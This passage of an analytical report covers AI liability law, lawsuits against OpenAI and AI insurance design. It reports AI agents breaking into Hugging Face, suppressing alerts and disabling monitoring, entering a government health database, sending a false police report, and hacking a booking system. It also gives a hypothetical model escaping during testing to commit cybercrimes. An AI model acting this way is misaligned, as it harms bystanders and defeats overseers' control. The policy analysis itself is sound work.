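The developer with $50 billion could not pay $450 billion of the damage from a $500 billion disaster. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the unpaid damage averages $4.5 billion. Suppose the weakness that might cause the disaster also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident that a court would recognise as a near miss. Punitive damages of $22.5 billion for the near miss ($4.5 billion / 0.2) would make the developer pay that $4.5 billion on average, and it could afford them.

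If the $1 billion precaution halved the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of a disaster, it would save the developer $2.25 billion in expected punitive damages. With the $250 million from before, the total savings would be $2.5 billion, which is exactly what the precaution is worth to society and enough for the developer to buy it.

The fine depends on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. If the true chance was 0.1%, the fine should have been about $2.25 billion, a tenth of the amount charged. Opposing experts could honestly disagree by that much, and an overcharge that large could stop a developer from releasing useful models. The method also assumes that small accidents and disasters have the same causes. A developer could save money by preventing small failures without reducing the risk of a disaster, and some disasters might happen without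 a near miss first.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss cost its victim $10 million, punitive damages of nine times that would be $90 million, or 0.4% of $22.5 billion. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation and might still fail in court. It would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses.

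### Lawsuits and laws in December 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance (interference with rights a community shares). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any money the company obtained improperly, surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants.

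The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At 80 violations per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a million customers saw a misleading safety claim and each counted as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Neither penalty would compensate Hugging Face.

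*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. If other developers have the same problem, that might help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard, but this may not be enough, since the tugboat's owners could have argued the same.

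At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbots when Florida filed its case on 1 June, which Florida says was the first by any state. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. The claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, so he could lose his own money, much as the New England bankers could lose their wives' property.

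Private claimants include users and bystanders:

- Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines product liability with negligence and *negligent undertaking*, which means taking on a job that protects others and doing it carelessly.
- A business owner is suing over faulty legal guidance and wants OpenAI to honour a contract that ChatGPT tried to sign, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*.
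- A woman says that ChatGPT helped her stalker write long, authoritative-looking documents about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers her case.
- Four nonprofits sued five leading AI companies on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want the court to restrain the companies, not to award damages.

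The Trump administration has supported liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better. On 9 October a new federal task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it didn't specify what would happen if they didn't comply. Yet in March the administration had called for limits on AI developers' liability. Legal experts also doubt that existing federal law is strong enough to do what the administration now wants.

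Congress could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. If the company withholds relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

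A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a careless AI company had caused harm. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. People whose losses fall outside the product rules must therefore rely on national law.

### Does liability discourage developers from looking?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but thinks that any liability rule can discourage developers from investigating their own models. Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot makes some users' delusions worse. A study would cost $2 million and have a 50% chance of confirming the problem. If it did, the developer could fix the chatbot and avoid $15 million in future damages. But people the chatbot has already harmed could use the study in court, which would add $40 million to what the developer owes them.

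On average, the study costs $22 million ($2 million plus half of $40 million) and saves $7.5 million. A developer that cared only about money would be $14.5 million better off skipping the study. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

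Even under strict liability, developers would have reason to avoid creating evidence against themselves. Proof that a developer knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused harm would cost the developer even more, because the victim would have to prove little else. A developer might also publish a model for anyone to download instead of running it on its own computers, which is riskier but leaves no logs showing which model a criminal used.

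Kierans and colleagues argue instead that good records reduce a developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation of safety work could greatly reduce an operator's liability. But nuclear operators already have to investigate their plants, so they gain nothing by staying ignorant. Records also help mainly when they show that the company did well, and the developer with the suspicious chatbot expects an investigation to find problems.

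OpenAI's recent behaviour gives some support to each side. According to Boone, California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own October report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company might well advise against publishing such findings. But OpenAI published both reports after California announced its investigation in September, so the threat of a lawsuit did not stop it. On the other hand, Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more losses of control. Fear of liability could explain that, but so could embarrassment.

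Disclosure duties can help if they cover the right events. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A reader discussing *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban on misleading statements would lead companies to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because they must publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model, but they can still be vague.

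Legislators could also make ignorance more expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harm, or did not hire independent evaluators. If such a law added $50 million in damages, and a developer that had not studied its chatbot had a 40% chance of paying it, ignorance would cost $20 million on average. Ignorance saves only $14.5 million, so the study would be worthwhile. Directors who had not hired independent evaluators could also be personally liable after a catastrophe.

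Courts could also give credit for candour by reducing punitive damages for a developer that found a problem and reported it promptly. American courts already do something similar for repairs. A claimant generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident as proof that it was careless, because otherwise companies might leave dangerous things unrepaired. Full protection for safety studies would go too far, since a developer could then find a danger, publish it and carry on selling the product. Credit should depend on fixing the problem as well as reporting it.

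Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough, and wants independent bodies with legal power to check that developers are investigating their models. His argument is mostly about incentives, and nobody has measured how much AI safety research developers have avoided because of liability. But extra damages come too late if the danger a developer chose not to study is catastrophic.

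### Dividing the blame between developer and deployer

The business that puts a model to use, its *deployer*, also makes a safety judgment. In the drug overdose example, the clinic decided that its nurses could trust the assistant. If the developer and the clinic were both careless, a court could divide the damages between them, as in the S&P case.

The law on this is unsettled. Axios describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The man gave the instruction, but he may not have expected a crime. The company that made the model might have trained it to refuse, and any company that customised the agent might have limited its access. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that other companies whose choices contributed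 to the harm should bear a share.

The developer's published assessment affects how blame is divided between the developer and the clinic. If the assessment said that a pharmacist must check every dose and the clinic skipped the check, more of the blame would fall on the clinic. If it said that dosing errors were very unlikely, the clinic could argue that it had relied on the developer's judgment. Developers therefore have a reason to warn about everything, but a clinic that gets 200 warnings will struggle to tell which ones matter, much as investors could not tell which downgrades were defensive.

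How much the patient receives can depend on whether each company can pay. Suppose damages are $10 million, the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the clinic, and the clinic has only $1 million. In some places each company owes only its own share, so the patient gets $7 million from the developer and $1 million from the clinic. In others the patient can collect the whole amount from either company, so the developer pays $9 million and the patient gets the full $10 million.

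A developer with a popular model can shift the loss again by contractually requiring clinics to reimburse any damages it has to pay. The patient, who never signed the contract, can still sue the developer. But if the clinic can afford to reimburse it, the developer loses nothing when its safety judgment is wrong, and the clinic pays for a mistake it had little chance of detecting.

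## Insurance: putting an insurer's capital behind the assessment

A clinic that may have to pay for an AI developer's mistake can buy insurance. The insurer then has to judge how dangerous the AI system is, and it loses money if it judges badly.

### From the estimate to the claim

Suppose an insurer covers 100 clinics that use AI assistants to recommend drug doses. It estimates that each clinic has a 2% chance per year of causing a $5 million injury, so it expects to pay $100,000 per clinic a year. It adds $30,000 per clinic for inspections and running costs. It also holds $20 million of investors' capital for bad years. If the investors want 10% a year for risking that money, each clinic must contribute another $20,000, which brings the annual premium to $150,000.

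The insurer can also attach conditions. Suppose each clinic could halve its risk by spending $30,000 to have a pharmacist check unusual doses. The insurer would save $50,000 per clinic on average, so it could offer a $40,000 discount for the check and leave each side $10,000 better off. Without the discount, an insured clinic would have little financial reason to pay for the check. Insurers also limit this moral hazard by making customers pay the first part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing claims from customers who broke the terms.

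If the true risk is 4%, claims will average $20 million a year, and the insurer will lose about $8 million a year after costs. It should notice fairly soon, because it will see about four injuries a year instead of two. But an insurer that underestimates a once-in-a-century disaster could collect premiums for decades before discovering its mistake, like the fund manager with the hidden risk.

### When one failure hits every policy

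If the clinics' accidents are independent, this insurer is fairly safe. After costs, it has $12 million in premiums and $20 million in capital, enough to pay six claims. The chance of seven or more claims in a year is about 0.4%.

But suppose all 100 clinics use the same model, and a faulty update makes it recommend dangerous doses everywhere. Each clinic still has a 2% chance of an injury, and claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer now pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and owes $500 million in the other. With $32 million, it could pay about six cents on the dollar. To pay in full, it would need about $445 million in capital, and each clinic's premium would rise to about $575,000 even though its risk of an injury had not changed.

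AI insurers face this problem because many businesses rely on the same few models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, consider this concentration the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. Most other AI losses resemble ones that insurers already handle, such as professional mistakes or fraud.

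### When insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out a two-step test of whether insurance will reduce harm despite moral hazard. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and could gain if more developers had to buy cover. He says the company did not fund the research.

Whether insurance makes firms more careful depends on how careless they would be without it. A firm that understands its risks and expects to pay for all the harm it causes already has good reason to be careful, so insurance can only weaken that reason. Insurance can help if the firm is judgment-proof, if its founders are overconfident, or if it is racing competitors for customers. It can also help when firms leave safety research to each other. If a new safeguard costs $50 million to develop and would save each of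 five developers $20 million, no developer will pay for it alone. An insurer that covers all five would save $100 million in claims, so it would have a reason to pay.

The second step is to ask whether the insurer can observe and influence its customers. Trout finds that insurers make more effort when they have a few large customers rather than many small ones, and that specialists do better than general insurers. Clear legal liability also matters, because if a court might excuse a careless customer, an insurer may save more money by hiring good lawyers than by preventing accidents.

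The evidence he collects is mixed. In studies of frequent, minor pollution, insurance sometimes made firms less careful, and at best it helped slightly. Insurance seems to have reduced large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. In one American study, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and monitoring then made them 30% safer. An insurer can record every time a driver brakes hard, but it has no equally simple way to measure how careful an AI developer is.

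Trout concludes that for AI, insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm bystanders. Unlike customers, bystanders cannot pressure a developer by refusing to buy an unsafe product. One of his examples, published before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

### The case for a narrow compulsory scheme

Few developers would buy enough catastrophe cover voluntarily, so Trout wants governments to require it. He contrasts two versions:

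| | Version he expects to achieve little | Version he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small product failures | Named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers independent of any one developer |

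The ban on using subsidiaries as insurers matters because large technology companies already do this. When a company's own subsidiary pays a claim, the company as a whole still bears the loss, and the subsidiary is unlikely to challenge its parent's safety judgment.

Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford. But he expects that ordinary insurers won't provide much more than $500 million. To get more, developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they did not, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

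In a mutual insurer with five equal members, a $2 billion accident would cost each member $400 million, so each would have reason to object to a reckless rival. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and another AIUC colleague say the mutual would enforce standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared safety research. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would encourage developers to form a mutual by making them share the cost of each other's catastrophic failures.

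The members would share some interests that conflict with the public's. They would all like low premiums and fast launches, and they might all underestimate the same danger. Trout answers that no single member would control the board, but this protects against one reckless developer, not against optimism that the members share. He also concedes that a monopoly insurer could have reason to keep safety standards low under negligence law. Courts often judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does, so better practice at one developer could make the others liable. This is one reason he prefers strict liability.

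Compulsory cover would do little to increase the money available to victims of the richest developers. Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and Google and Microsoft have assets worth far more. For such companies, the main benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

### What cyber insurers did

Insurers have covered hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s, so their record is some guide to what AI insurers might do. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two American academics, studied that record in 2025 and concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to make companies more secure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarises their findings in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers competed on price and coverage,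 and they set shallow security requirements that they enforced inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

Some insurers made it harder for customers to learn from an attack. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in which lawyers the insurer provided stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could have become evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of losing a lawsuit but made another attack more likely.

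In earlier work, Schwarcz and the insurance law scholar Kenneth Abraham identified a general reason why insurers may not invest in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $50,000 to make a customer more secure, which cuts expected claims by $40,000 a year. The insurer must keep the customer for more than a year to recover its money, but a rival that spent nothing can offer the newly secure customer a lower price at the next renewal.

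Trout replies that cyber insurers have at least priced the risk well overall. Claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, even though two huge attacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion. But much of the NotPetya loss fell on other kinds of policy, which weakens this evidence. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Profits also don't show that customers became safer, since an insurer can stay profitable by raising prices as attacks increase. More encouragingly, many cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second login step.

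The record counts most against schemes in which many insurers compete to sell compulsory cover. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance to IVOs because insurers would have their own capital at risk, but cyber insurers also had their own capital at risk. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and a single specialist would have no rivals to take the customers it had made safer. This criticism therefore applies less to Trout's narrow scheme, although nobody has tried it for AI.

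### Exclusions spread through ordinary policies

Most businesses insured against AI accidents are covered by default, because their ordinary policies predate generative AI and don't mention it. The industry calls this *silent cover*. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report led by AIUC put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. The insurers had charged nothing for that exposure.

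More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to add AI exclusions to their policies, mostly using standard wording that became available in January 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

The broadest exclusions would leave large gaps in cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. The organisation that writes much of the industry's standard wording confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

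CSIS cites a table that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight common types of business policy. The table lists the loss as excluded in 90 of the 112 combinations. That count overstates the gap in cover, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a loss. Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about uninsurable AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and specialist cover is developing.

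That specialist cover is still small:

- Munich Re pays when an AI system's measured accuracy falls below an agreed level.
- Armilla covers false outputs, poor performance and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer.
- AIUC covers AI agents up to $50 million, on condition that the customer passes an audit against its safety standard. Outside evaluators repeat their checks every quarter.
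- AXA XL covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not businesses that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers specialise in different threats. The researchers relied mainly on insurers' public descriptions, which can suggest broader cover than the contracts provide.

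The leading developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of their books and is using its own funds. Developers also pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous twelve months' fees, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A clinic that paid $60,000 in fees over those twelve months and then faced a $5 million injury claim could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI.

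### Why insurers are retreating

CSIS gives two main reasons for the retreat. One failure could produce thousands of claims, and insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurers therefore can't tell careful customers from careless ones, and at any single price the careless ones are most eager to buy. The size of a typical claim is also hard to estimate, since past AI losses range from about 800 Canadian dollars, for wrong advice from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion.

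CSIS recommends a shared database of AI incidents and licensed IVOs whose findings insurers could use. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, sponsored the research, but the lack of information is well documented. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, also want regulators to collect incident data.

Insurers lose little by refusing too much business. In the clinic example, an insurer that wrongly refuses cover gives up at most the $20,000 a year that would have gone to its investors. If the clinic then stops using an assistant worth $300,000 a year to it, the clinic loses fifteen times as much. Exclusions can therefore act as false alarms that harm businesses and their customers.

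Bystanders may get nothing even when an AI company is insured, because liability insurance pays only if the company is legally responsible. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the agents broke in. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed. If Hugging Face has no valid claim, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent similar break-ins.

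### Who pays above the limit: the nuclear scheme

Every insurance policy has a limit, and a disaster can cost more. American nuclear power companies faced this problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a major reactor accident in full. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It now divides the cost of an accident into layers, with roughly these amounts:

| Damage | Who pays |
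|---|---|
| First $500 million | The operator's insurer |
| Next $15 billion | All the nuclear operators, up to about $158 million for each reactor |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically, though Congress has promised to consider compensation |

The operators pay for the second layer only after an accident. Their legal liability ends where that layer does, at about $15.5 billion. If an accident did $30 billion of damage, the victims would depend on Congress for the other $14.5 billion. CSIS describes the federal government as backing both private layers, but no fund exists to pay the excess, and the cost would fall on taxpayers or the victims.

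The scheme gives operators a reason to watch each other, since all of them pay for a serious accident anywhere, but it gives the operator at fault less reason to be careful than an ordinary lawsuit would. An operator at fault with one reactor would contribute about $158 million to the second layer, roughly half a percent of the $30 billion, and every other operator would pay the same for each of its reactors. The operator at fault would also lose an expensive power station, which is a strong incentive to be careful. An AI developer might not have that incentive, because it might still be able to sell a model that had caused a disaster.

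The first layer shows more directly how an insurer can act as an assessor. American Nuclear Insurers, which insurers jointly formed to provide this cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those it finds riskier. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings agree to some extent with those of the government regulator and the industry's own safety body.

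According to CSIS, the AIUC-led report outlines an AI version of nuclear insurance, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers split a $20 billion pool equally, each would contribute up to $4 billion, about 25 times the contribution for one reactor. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using bonds to raise some of the money from investors instead.

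It would also be harder to agree on what counts as an AI accident than a nuclear one. Nuclear accidents happen at known reactors, but a faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of businesses. Merck's insurers argued that its policies didn't cover the NotPetya cyberattack because it was an act of war, and the dispute lasted until 2024. CSIS therefore wants any law to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who decides.

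### Charging developers before a disaster

Insurance depends on someone being able to pay afterwards. For larger disasters, some proposals would charge developers beforehand:

| Proposal | Who sets the price | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurer | The mutual | Victims, up to the limit |
| Government fee | An agency, using a survey of experts | Mainly safety research |
| "Apocalypse insurance" | Undecided | The people at risk, in advance |

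*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, and that the government take on liability for disasters no insurer could cover. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million.

The government would estimate the chance by surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them according to the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers that turn out more common than predicted earn more. Suppose respondents expect 10% of the group to call a risk high, and 20% do. Part of each expert's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share, so "high" earns ln(20/10) = 0.69. The other 80%, who say "low", earn ln(80/90) = −0.12. Unlike reciprocal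 scoring, this method can reward a minority view.

Honesty is the best strategy for experts only if they expect most others to be honest and have nothing else to gain. Developers gain from a low fee, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee. But a developer could still exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. The method also can't correct a mistake that most experts share.

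The design of the fee could also weaken its effect. Trout criticises the early nuclear scheme because the government charged operators according to their plants' power output, which gave them no reason to run a plant more carefully. He recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training. Unless the fee also reflected safeguards, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for training runs of equal size.

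No fund could compensate anyone after human extinction. *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023) argues that in a saner world, AI companies would have to buy "apocalypse insurance" at prices that made recklessness expensive. The premiums would go to the people at risk while they were still alive.

In the discussion under the post, one commenter tried to work out a price. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, or about $2,000 trillion, and spread the expected loss over 77 years:

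0.0038 × $2,000 trillion / 77 ≈ $100 billion a year

That is about $12 a year for each person alive. Someone who thought the risk was ten times as high would charge $1 trillion a year, and the superforecasters' record on ordinary questions does little to settle who is right. The commenter also worried that the price could stop a project with a 0.38% chance of ending the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. Another commenter said that some people would refuse any sum to accept a large risk of death, so a developer could never compensate everyone. So8res agreed that the idea was underspecified and said it was not meant as a policy. So8res's point was that risking other people's lives and property without being able to pay for them is a kind of theft.

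### Can anyone price a loss with no history?

Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well with little data. A 1981 study found that American nuclear premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Trout cites a later study of actual incidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers may partly have been lucky, because a premium that includes a large margin for uncertainty will look like a high estimate of the risk.

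Insurers have also missed dangers completely. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply. During the Covid pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price even a very uncertain danger if they have thought of it, but fail when they haven't. He therefore wants them to work through imagined AI disasters.

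AI insurers can also test a model before covering it, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor to failure. But the results go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, the newest agents at the end of a one-year policy could complete tasks eight times as long as the agents tested at the start could handle. Shorter policies and repeated tests would help with ordinary failures, such as wrong doses or leaked records, but much less with a catastrophe that no test could safely reproduce.

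Trout argues that even crude prices would help, because a premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage reckless expansion. But it would not reward the developer for being careful. The public also should not read the premium as a probability. In the clinic example, it nearly quadrupled when all the clinics used the same model, although each clinic's chance of an accident was still 2%.
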